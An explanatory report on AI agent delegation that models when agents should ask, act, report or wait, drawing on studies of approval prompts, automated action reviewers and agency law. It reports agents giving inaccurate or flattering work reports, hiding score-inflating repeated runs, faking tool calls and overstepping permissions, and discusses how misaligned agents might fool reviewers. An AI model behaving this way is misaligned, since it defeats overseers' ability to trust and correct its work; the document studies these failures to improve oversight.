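An agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that had always known it, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Information about inputs helped less at first but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because an agent can find some of it by looking around.

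These rows are based on only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, and the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of task. In software repair, an agent that learned the goal at the 90% point still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% when it never learned it. On simulated office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also records how often and when three older models asked without prompting, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the short tasks are a guide, asking about the goal that late would not help much.

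### How many wrong actions people stop

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But it limits $f$, the chance that a reviewer refuses a right action. People who refuse 3% of all prompts can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones, so the 2% in the calendar example is about the right size.

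To measure how often people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding session in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

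The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. A person who checked everything the reviewer let through would therefore have caught little more.

The human catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. People who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, which could explain part of the human decline.

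Anthropic was studying its own product, and published the results as its reasons for making it the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, whereas developers working on their own code have more reason to read a prompt and know more about what a command could destroy. On the other hand, these commands were clearly dangerous, and many of a real agent's mistakes are harder to spot. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same title, accepts that people tire of confirming commands, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

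Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode's automated reviewer. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. But unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real users doing their own work, and the difference again favored the automated reviewer.

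People also get used to older kinds of warning. In one field experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing apps on their own phones from a store that listed the permissions each app requested. They had learned to refuse four of these, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They refused 87% of the apps that requested one of the four at first but only 64% by the end, although they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The final rate was 76% among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance and 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same. The students probably caught far more than Anthropic's testers partly because they knew exactly what to look for.

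### The calendar example again

On Tuesday, ten minutes before the budget review, nobody can repair a wrong deletion in time. With a catch rate of 13.6%, asking prevents an expected loss of

$$0.05 \times 0.136 \times 1000 = 6.8,$$

but it still costs 10.95 in attention and mistaken refusals. Even at the 17% that testers managed early in a session, asking would prevent only 8.5. Fewer prompts alone wouldn't make this question worthwhile.

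But that doesn't justify letting the agent delete the entry unchecked, because the expected loss of 50 would exceed the expected benefit of 47.5.

| What happens on Tuesday | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent asks, and the team head catches 80% of errors | 26.55 |
| The agent leaves the entry alone | 0 |
| The agent deletes the entry without asking | −2.5 |
| The agent asks, and the team head catches 13.6% of errors | −6.65 |

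Asking a reviewer who hardly looks is worse than acting, but leaving the entry alone is better than either. Asking becomes the best of the three only if the team head catches at least about 27% of errors. Even at a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is better than acting once the possible loss exceeds about €1,610, though leaving the entry alone is still the best choice at those stakes.

The team head may well do better than 13.6% on a calendar they know, and the €10 attention cost is still an assumption. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that have adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. This suggests prompts take up a lot of time, but those users may differ from others in many ways.

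### Approving plans instead of steps

One way to raise the catch rate is to ask people to approve something they will read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. This shows that users engage more with plans than with commands, though the 39% isn't a catch rate, since a user may reject a safe plan just to change it.

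*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while the raw commands that make up most approval prompts give them the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

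A plan also comes before the work starts, when correcting the goal helps most. One question can also cover several actions. Suppose the agent finds several irreversible deletions like Tuesday's and lists them in one question. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking prevents an expected loss of €6.80 per entry. Mistaken refusals cost €0.95 per entry, and the €10 cost of the question is shared across the list. With two or more entries, asking is better than acting unchecked. This assumes that the team head reads every entry as carefully as a single one and takes no longer overall, which is hardly true of a list of forty.

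Plans can also be too general. If the agent had proposed to "remove duplicate meetings", the team head would have agreed, and the agent could still have deleted the wrong budget review. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do. The practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so repeated approval of a step is weak evidence that the user is happy for the agent to take it without asking.

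### Automated reviewers

Something still has to compare each step with the plan, and companies increasingly use a second model for this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Actions that only read files go ahead at once, as do narrow kinds of command the user has allowed in advance. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

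The reviewer checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then looks for exceptions and for signs that the user authorised it. For example, a request to clean up old branches of code doesn't authorise deleting the copies on a shared server. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A second pass reasons about the actions the first one stopped, which cuts mistaken blocks to 0.4% but also misses more of the dangerous ones.

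Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. This is much the same mistake as treating an answer to an information question as permission.

When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. So a mistaken block usually leads to one more attempt rather than the loss of the action's whole benefit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

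If a reviewer missed 17% of wrong deletions, wrongly blocked 0.4% of correct ones and took none of the team head's attention, Tuesday's deletion would be worth about 38.8, more than with a team head who caught 80% of errors. These rates come from coding and may not carry over to calendars, but they show how a reviewer could lead to fewer and better questions. If the agent asked the team head only about deletions the reviewer had blocked, it would ask about one in every 22 it proposed. More than nine in ten of those would be wrong, so a team head who knew this would have good reason to read the question.

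Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". This advice is consistent with the tester study if users read a few important requests closely, but not if they click through hundreds.

Other companies put the reviewer in a similar place. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides in place of the user whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. This agent gives a reason with each decision, according to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*. Sandboxes also reduce how often an agent has to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction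 Problem* reports Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

The reviewer in Cursor, a code editor, can open files before deciding whether to block an action, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on the script. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

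How much a reviewer can see may matter more than how strict it is. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several reviewers on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval. They ran auto mode with another company's model as the reviewer, so this doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. But the improvement is far smaller than the tester study would suggest. One likely reason is that the testers' commands were obviously dangerous, while in many of these tasks the danger isn't visible in the command. For instance, a standard command for clearing out old build files runs whatever instructions a file in the project contains, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

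Wu and colleagues therefore ran each command in a sandbox first, gave the reviewer a short list of the command's effects, and restored the previous state if the reviewer refused. In Claude Code, with the same models, this reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. On tasks where a project's own tool did damage that its name didn't reveal, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Seeing the effects also reduced mistaken refusals. In their own test system, a reviewer that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks when it didn't see the effects, and 1.0% when it did. Each decision typically took about three seconds.

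An approval screen that listed the eight people who would receive a cancellation might help a human reviewer in the same way. A trial run works only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. An agent can preview the cancellation notices, but once it has sent them, restoring the calendar entry doesn't take them back.

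## What a report can still repair

In the Monday version of the calendar example, a report prevented 90% of the loss from a wrong deletion, assuming the agent described the deletion correctly and the team head read the description at lunch.

Without those assumptions, the recovery share has three parts:

$$s = a \times t \times u.$$

The recovery share is $a \times t \times u$, where $a$ is the chance that the report is accurate enough to reveal a mistake, $t$ is the chance that somebody then reads it in time and notices the mistake, and $u$ is the share of the loss that this person can still undo. If $a$ is 0.9, $t$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.8, the recovery share is only 0.36.

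A team head who thought only about the undo button would estimate the repairable share at 0.8. With Monday's other numbers, asking would then prevent an expected loss of 8 but cause one of 10.95, so the agent should act. At the true share of 0.36, asking prevents an expected loss of 25.6, so the agent should ask. A perfect undo button would raise the share to only 0.45, and perfectly accurate reports would raise it to 0.40. Always reading the report in time would raise it to 0.72, just below the 0.73 at which acting becomes better.

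All three parts concern cases where the action was wrong, and reports are probably worse in those cases. An agent that mistakes Tuesday's review for a leftover will report that it removed a duplicate. A busy reader has no reason to question that, because the report repeats the mistake that led to the deletion.

### How accurate agents' reports are

Several groups have compared coding agents' reports with the logs of what the agents did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used agents for their own work. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported.

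That doesn't mean $a$ is 0.63. Some of the errors would hardly matter to someone trying to undo a mistake. One agent wrote that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had grown to only 10. Other errors could have stopped the developer from looking any further. One agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the code, and another reported that a fix was live and healthy, although the health check had covered the previous version.

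Correcting such errors also takes effort. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. The median case took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, and a tenth of cases took more than half an hour. The sample includes only errors that users noticed. Misreported actions also made up 10.3% of the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of delegation failures.

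Reports also leave a lot out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also used SWE-chat, so their evidence isn't independent of Yang and colleagues'. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Most of these omissions are harmless, since nobody wants to read about every file an agent opened. But an agent could mention every irreversible command without making its reports noticeably longer, because only 0.3% of all actions matched a pattern for such commands, or about one for every five sessions.

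When agents departed from their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. A principal who approved the plan would most need an accurate report in those cases. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how many claims were false, because the model they used as a judge often disagreed with a human reader. But their hand-checked examples include an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

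In a more controlled experiment, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a collection and report the scope of their review. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

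Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there were files left to check. Smyth and colleagues built large, demanding collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all tasks, and a task like tidying a calendar gives an agent much less to skip.

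A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new training method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores, and their transcripts show that they knew the scores would be inflated. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion, but in either case the researchers had to check every result themselves.

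Another model can do some of that checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. If a detector like this caught 87% of the inaccurate reports in the example, and the agent corrected them, $a$ would rise from 0.9 to about 0.99. The recovery share would rise only from 0.36 to 0.39, because half the reports would still go unread until it was too late.

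### Giving the principal time to undo

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the task features that should determine how much freedom an agent has. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, while sending the email or deleting the database is not. An agent can often do most of a job reversibly and leave the irreversible step for later.

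| Design | How it works | Part it mainly raises | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message but doesn't send it | Undoing | The principal has to send every message |
| Branch | The agent edits a separate copy of the code | Undoing | It can't take back effects outside the code, such as emails |
| Trash folder | Deleted items stay recoverable for a fixed period | Undoing and reading in time | Somebody has to miss the item before the period ends |
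| Delayed sending | A message waits before it leaves | Reading in time | Correct messages wait too |
| Notice with a veto window | The agent announces an action and goes ahead unless the principal objects | Reading in time | The agent also goes ahead if nobody saw the notice |
| Summary ordered by consequence | The report begins with the actions that are hardest to undo | Reading in time | The agent has to recognise which ones those are |

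A draft is a way of asking first, since nothing is sent until the principal acts. The veto window works much better in practice if its length suits the reader ("How much disagreement delegation can bear").

Suppose the team head checks messages at random moments, once every four hours on average. The chance of reading a notice within $w$ hours is then $1-e^{-w/4}$, which is 4% for a ten-minute window and 22% for an hour. It takes almost three hours to reach 50% and more than nine to reach 90%. With the five-minute limit that let a Friday agent cancel its group's research meeting, the chance would have been 2%. A trash folder that keeps items for thirty days gives anyone who reads the report more than enough time to restore them, but it doesn't help someone who only discovers the loss at the end of the year.

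An agent can time its actions around when people usually read their messages. If the team head reads reports at lunch, the agent can delete the calendar entry in the morning and hold the eight cancellation notices until two o'clock. The team head can then catch a mistake before any guest receives a wrong notice.

The order of a summary matters because people stop reading. If the agent lists forty actions in random order and the team head reads the first five, there is a 12.5% chance that the deletion is among them. Listing the deletion first makes it almost certain that the team head will see it, provided the agent knows that it is the action most worth checking.

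### What to put in the report

For the calendar, a useful report might read as follows:

> I deleted Tuesday's "Budget review". You asked me to tidy the calendar. I assumed the meeting had moved to Thursday because the guest lists nearly match, but I found no message about a move. Cancellation notices will go to eight people at 14:00. Until then, "Restore" brings the entry back and stops the notices.

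The report covers what the agent did, on what authority, what it assumed and how to reverse it. The assumption is probably the most useful part. A team head who knows there are two separate budget reviews will spot the mistake without opening the calendar or reading a log. "I removed a duplicate meeting" would be shorter, but it presents the agent's guess as a fact.

If the report quotes the request that the agent took as permission, the team head can see how far the agent stretched it and judge, for example, whether "tidy" was meant to include deleting things. The automated reviewer in Claude Code failed mostly by wrongly concluding that the user had agreed to an action, and an agent can make the same mistake about its own actions.

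The instructions for undoing the action need a deadline, since the team head may otherwise not read the report until the evening. They should also cover side effects. Restoring the entry after 14:00 would still leave eight guests believing that the meeting was off, so a later report would also have to offer to send them a correction.

For longer tasks, the report should also link its claims to evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish between claims about actions and claims about outcomes. An agent can support "I edited the file" by linking to the edit, but "the bug is fixed" needs a link to the test that showed it. They suggest that the software displaying the report could flag any claimed outcome that has no such check in the log. This would have exposed the agent that reported passing tests without running them.

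### When more information is on its way

Instead of acting immediately or asking, an agent can sometimes learn what it needs by waiting. Suppose the team has reserved a second venue in case too many people register for the workshop. Registration closes on Wednesday. The agent can save €300 by cancelling the second venue today, or €250 by cancelling on Wednesday. Another customer would book the cancelled venue immediately, and if the team turned out to need it, the loss would be €1,000. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the team won't need it.

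Cancelling today has an expected value of

$$0.8 \times 300 - 0.2 \times 1000 = 40.$$

That is positive, so an agent that compared cancelling now with keeping the venue for good would cancel. But if it waits until Wednesday, it can cancel if the venue is unnecessary and keep it otherwise, which is worth $0.8 \times 250 = 200$. Waiting is therefore €160 better than cancelling now.

Arrow and Fisher developed this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Henry did so in the same year. Economists call the benefit *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, it is €200. Without the registration figures, cancelling on Wednesday would have an expected value of $0.8 \times 250 - 0.2 \times 1000 = 0$, so the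 whole value of waiting comes from what the agent learns.

To generalise, let $p$ be the chance that the action is right, $g_1$ the gain from acting now, $g_2$ the gain from acting later and $L$ the loss if the action is wrong. If the agent will know the answer by the later date, it should act now only when

$$p(g_1-g_2) > (1-p)(1-s)L.$$

The left side includes only the extra gain from acting early, because the agent can still get the rest by waiting. For the venue, where $s$ is 0, the agent should cancel today only if it is more than 95% sure. If no further information were coming, 77% would be enough.

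Suppose the venue agreed to hold cancelled bookings for a few days, so that the team head could undo the cancellation after reading the agent's report. By the inequality, an agent with 80% confidence should then cancel today rather than wait for Wednesday's figures, as long as the recovery share is above 0.8.

The argument depends on the information arriving whatever the agent does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". For example, registration closes on Wednesday whether or not the agent cancels anything. But an agent that wants to know whether anyone still uses an old folder could wait a month and learn nothing. If it moved the folder to the trash, anyone who needed it would soon complain and get it back. The agent would learn more by acting, as long as it started with a step it could reverse.

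### When waiting does the harm

In other cases, nobody can undo the harm caused by waiting. At two in the morning, the agent notices that an automatic mailing is sending the workshop's guests one another's medical details. The team head is asleep and will answer at eight. The agent can pause the mailing, which would cause €150 of trouble if the guests had agreed to share the information. If they hadn't, every hour of sending does €600 of damage.

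Let $q$ be the chance that the mailing is a mistake, $H$ the harm per hour, $T$ the hours until somebody answers and $C$ the harm from an unnecessary pause. The agent should pause at once if

$$qHT > (1-q)C.$$

With a six-hour wait, pausing has the lower expected loss whenever the agent thinks the chance of a mistake is above 4%. If it thinks the chance is 70%, the expected loss is €2,520 from waiting and €45 from pausing. Asking first normally protects the principal because nothing happens until somebody approves, but here it lets the harm continue during the wait.

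The agent can still send its question while the mailing is paused. It should choose the smallest step that stops the harm. Deleting the mailing list would also stop the emails, but the team head couldn't restart them in the morning.

Sometimes the agent can't avoid an irreversible outcome. Suppose the last suitable venue for a workshop will go to another customer at five o'clock unless the agent pays a non-refundable €500 deposit, and the team head is on a flight until six. If the workshop is going ahead, losing the venue would leave the team €2,000 worse off. The agent should pay the deposit if the chance that the workshop is going ahead is above 20%. Waiting for more information wouldn't help, because it would arrive an hour after the venue had gone.

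Allowing an agent to act alone in emergencies also creates a loophole, because the agent can act alone more often by treating more situations as emergencies. It may do this through poor judgment rather than any wish to escape control. Defining in advance what counts as an emergency would help.

### Rules from agency law

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law on people who act for others, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of the act, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. Authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. A standing permission to delete duplicates would therefore not cover Tuesday's review if someone had just attached a new agenda to it.

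In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) sets out how these rules might apply to AI. An agent must interpret its instructions reasonably, given what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. It also has a duty to inform, which requires a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, if it knows the principal would want them or if they are material to its duties. The repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test would surely count as such facts.

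The emergency rule that Kolt describes applies only to appointing a subagent, meaning someone to do part of the agent's work on its behalf. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to do this. It doesn't in emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances when it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. Those conditions would make a sensible test for AI agents more generally. The two o'clock mailing passes this test, but it wouldn't if the team head had left a number for urgent calls and the agent hadn't called that number.

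A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to the specific act. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If the agent deleted a live meeting but reported removing a duplicate, the team head's reply of "Fine" would not ratify the deletion.

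One of DeMott's cases shows how strictly courts can apply this. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that this did not clearly follow, because nothing he had signed indicated that he approved the deal.

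Silence is generally not ratification, though it can count if past dealings give the other side reason to read it as approval, or if the principal knowingly keeps the benefit. An agent that acts and reports will often get no reply. It would be a mistake to treat every unanswered report as permission to do the same again, since many may never have been read.

Ratification can also be unfair to outsiders. If an agent books a venue without authority, the principal can look for a better price before deciding whether to honour the booking, while the venue turns other customers away. DeMott compares this to a one-sided option, which is valuable to the principal even if it goes unused. The recovery share also leaves out harm to outsiders when it includes only the principal's losses. A team head who restores the budget review may have lost little, but a guest may have booked a train around the cancellation.

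The comparison with AI has limits. Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program can't be an agent in law. The duty to inform depends on what the agent knows, and Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. The law also relies on incentives, since a human agent who hides a mistake risks losing money or a career. An AI agent has no money to lose, and many of its failures come from a lack of competence that no penalty would fix.

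The software around an AI agent can record every action as it happens, which gives AI agents one advantage over human ones. A principal who doubts the report can check the log, but the agent must not be able to tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents tried to cheat on a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

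## Doubt about the agent's alignment

Under *alignment uncertainty*, the principal doubts whether the agent pursues the principal's aims at all. The bias in "How much disagreement delegation can bear", by contrast, was a known amount that the principal could allow for. An agent that fakes entries in its own log changes several parts of the calculation: it is more likely to have done something wrong, the principal is less likely to detect deception in its requests, and its reports are little help in putting things right.

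### Two kinds of agent

This illustrative calculation extends the example of Monday's calendar deletion, which the team head could mostly repair after reading an honest report. Suppose the team head can't tell whether the agent is aligned or misaligned. If it is aligned, the earlier numbers still apply. If it is misaligned, it picks a wrong deletion half the time, words its requests so that the team head catches only 40% of the wrong deletions, and sends reports that don't help the team head repair any of the damage.

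| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong, $q$ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Catch rate, $d$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recovery share, $s$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss that asking prevents | 4 | 200 |
| Attention and mistaken refusals | 10.95 | 10.5 |
| Net gain from asking | −6.95 | 189.5 |

If $m$ is the chance that the agent is misaligned, asking is better than acting when

$$189.5\,m > 6.95\,(1-m),$$

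which holds once $m$ passes about 3.5%. A small doubt is enough because asking an aligned agent to wait wastes €7, while letting a misaligned one go ahead loses almost €190.

At a 5% chance of misalignment, asking prevents a loss of 13.8, which is more than the 10.9 lost by asking. A team head who averaged each row separately would underestimate this benefit, because the frequent errors, the poor catch rate and the useless reports all belong to the same agent. The average error rate is 7%, the average catch rate is 78% and the average recovery share is 86%. Multiplying these averages together suggests that asking prevents a loss of only about 8, which is less than the loss from asking.

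Now suppose the misaligned agent is much better at presenting its case, and the team head catches only 5% of its wrong deletions. Asking is then better than acting only if the chance of misalignment is above about 32%. But at that level of doubt, both options lose more than €100 on average, and leaving the entry alone would be far better. The table compares all three options.

| Share of a misaligned agent's errors that the reviewer catches | Act and report is best | Asking first is best | Leaving the entry alone is best |
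|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 1.8% | 1.8% to 29% | Above 29% |
| 40% | Below 3.5% | 3.5% to 11% | Above 11% |
| 5% | Below 8.2% | Never | Above 8.2% |

The percentages in the last three columns are the chances that the agent is misaligned. If the reviewer can check independently, doubt about the agent's alignment is a strong reason for it to ask first. If the reviewer can't, doubt is a reason to narrow what the agent is permitted to do, so that it doesn't delete other people's meetings at all. With these numbers, asking is never the best option if the reviewer catches less than about 18% of the misaligned agent's errors. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands that nobody had tried to disguise.

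An independent check here means opening the calendar or calling the person who arranged the meeting. Reading the agent's reasons more carefully doesn't count, because the agent that wrote them may be misaligned. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automated reviewer for the same reason.

The team head also has to estimate $m$, and people may misjudge it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can delegate a decision to an AI to save attention. It finds that they overestimate how closely the AI's choices will match those of people in general and their own, which can distort the decision to delegate. For example, a team head might assume that any sensible assistant would leave a live meeting alone, and so never consider whether this one would.

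### Trusting an agent with everything or with one kind of decision

A principal who doubts an agent's alignment can delegate only some kinds of decisions to it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out how aligned an agent must be before a principal delegates every kind of decision to it, and how much less alignment is enough for delegating only one kind.

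They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values but may have different beliefs. The principal *totally trusts* the agent if, on learning that the agent expects any quantity to be at least some amount, the principal would expect that too. In symbols,

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \geq t] \geq t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every amount $t$, where $E_\pi$ is the principal's expectation and $E$ the agent's. For example, a team head who learned only that the agent expected at least 40 guests would also expect at least 40. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to such an agent exactly when this condition holds.

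Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ as well. Delegating every decision now requires the agent to be almost perfectly aligned. They prove that if the principal would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Roughly, if the principal would side against some type of agent on even one pair of options, there would be a decision that matters only when the agent is of that type, and the principal would want to keep that decision.

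People don't hand over every possible decision, but giving a general-purpose agent free access to their email, files and bank account comes fairly close. The theorem is much less restrictive for an agent that does one job.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price that nobody knows yet. The agent thinks rain is either 60% or 40% likely. It is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and never does when it says 40%. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys the bet only when it will rain and gains 0.25 on average, compared with 0 on average if the principal decided alone. At a price of 0.9, neither would buy. Delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at any price, but the two can still disagree about a particular bet. If the principal learned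 that the agent had said 60%, the principal would want to buy at 0.9 and the agent would refuse.

The agent in this example shares the principal's values, so its only fault is in its beliefs. Another of their examples adds a fault in its values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal, who knows nothing more, would open it and get 2 on average. Before deciding whether to open it, the agent learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. But it also either overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues every payoff by 3, with equal probability. Working through the cases shows that an agent with this fault gets the principal 1.92 on average, slightly less than the principal would get alone. An agent with the same information and no fault gets 2.33. The faulty agent does so little damage that a principal who can't tell the two apart should delegate if there is more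 than a 20% chance that the agent is sound.

The answer also depends on the agent's *reach*, meaning the options open to it. In a third example, the principal can come across three boxes, and the agent can come across those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average contents are worth having. If every available box is equally likely to turn up, the principal gets 0.67 on average and the agent gets 1.9, so the principal would gain by using the agent for any fee below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to minimise the principal's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than the principal's best.

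Giving an agent more reach can also make things worse. An agent that can email the whole company has options that a team head would never consider, and some of them are terrible. The principal can't easily change an agent's values or knowledge, but can decide which accounts it may use.

### Limits for an agent that might be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask which decisions to leave to an AI that may be working against its designer. In their setup, the AI chooses which patients receive a treatment that is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The designer knows what share of each patient group the treatment would help, but can't check the AI's individual choices.

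One model assigns two payoffs to any set of limits on the AI. In the best case, the AI is aligned and circumstances give it as much scope as possible to do good. In the worst case, the AI does as much harm as it can, and circumstances give it as much scope as possible to do so. The designer chooses the limits that maximise a weighted average of the two payoffs. Putting more weight on the worst case leads to more caution.

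The designer can fix how many patients in each group the AI treats, and can limit what the AI finds out about them. Suppose the treatment would help 400 of 900 patients, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8.

| Arrangement | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with full information | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
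| AI with limited information | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

With full information, an aligned AI finds exactly the 400 patients who would benefit, and a hostile one finds 400 who wouldn't. In the third row, the designer supplies only information that can't be used to pick out a group in which fewer than a third of patients would benefit. An aligned AI can still find 150 patients whom the treatment would help. A hostile one can, at worst, choose 150 patients of whom the treatment would help 50 and harm 100.

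Limiting the number of treatments isn't enough by itself. Fudenberg and Liang show that if the AI has full information, each unit of best-case gain comes with a unit of worst-case loss, whatever the limit. A lower limit therefore reduces the potential gain and the potential loss equally, and a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should exclude the AI.

The limit on numbers still prevents one kind of deception. In the first version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) describe a treatment that would help 40% of a population. A hostile AI could report that it would help two thirds of a certain 60% of people and nobody else. That agrees with the known average, so the designer would treat the whole 60%, and possibly none of them would benefit. With a fixed number of treatments, the AI can still choose the wrong people, but it can't increase the number treated.

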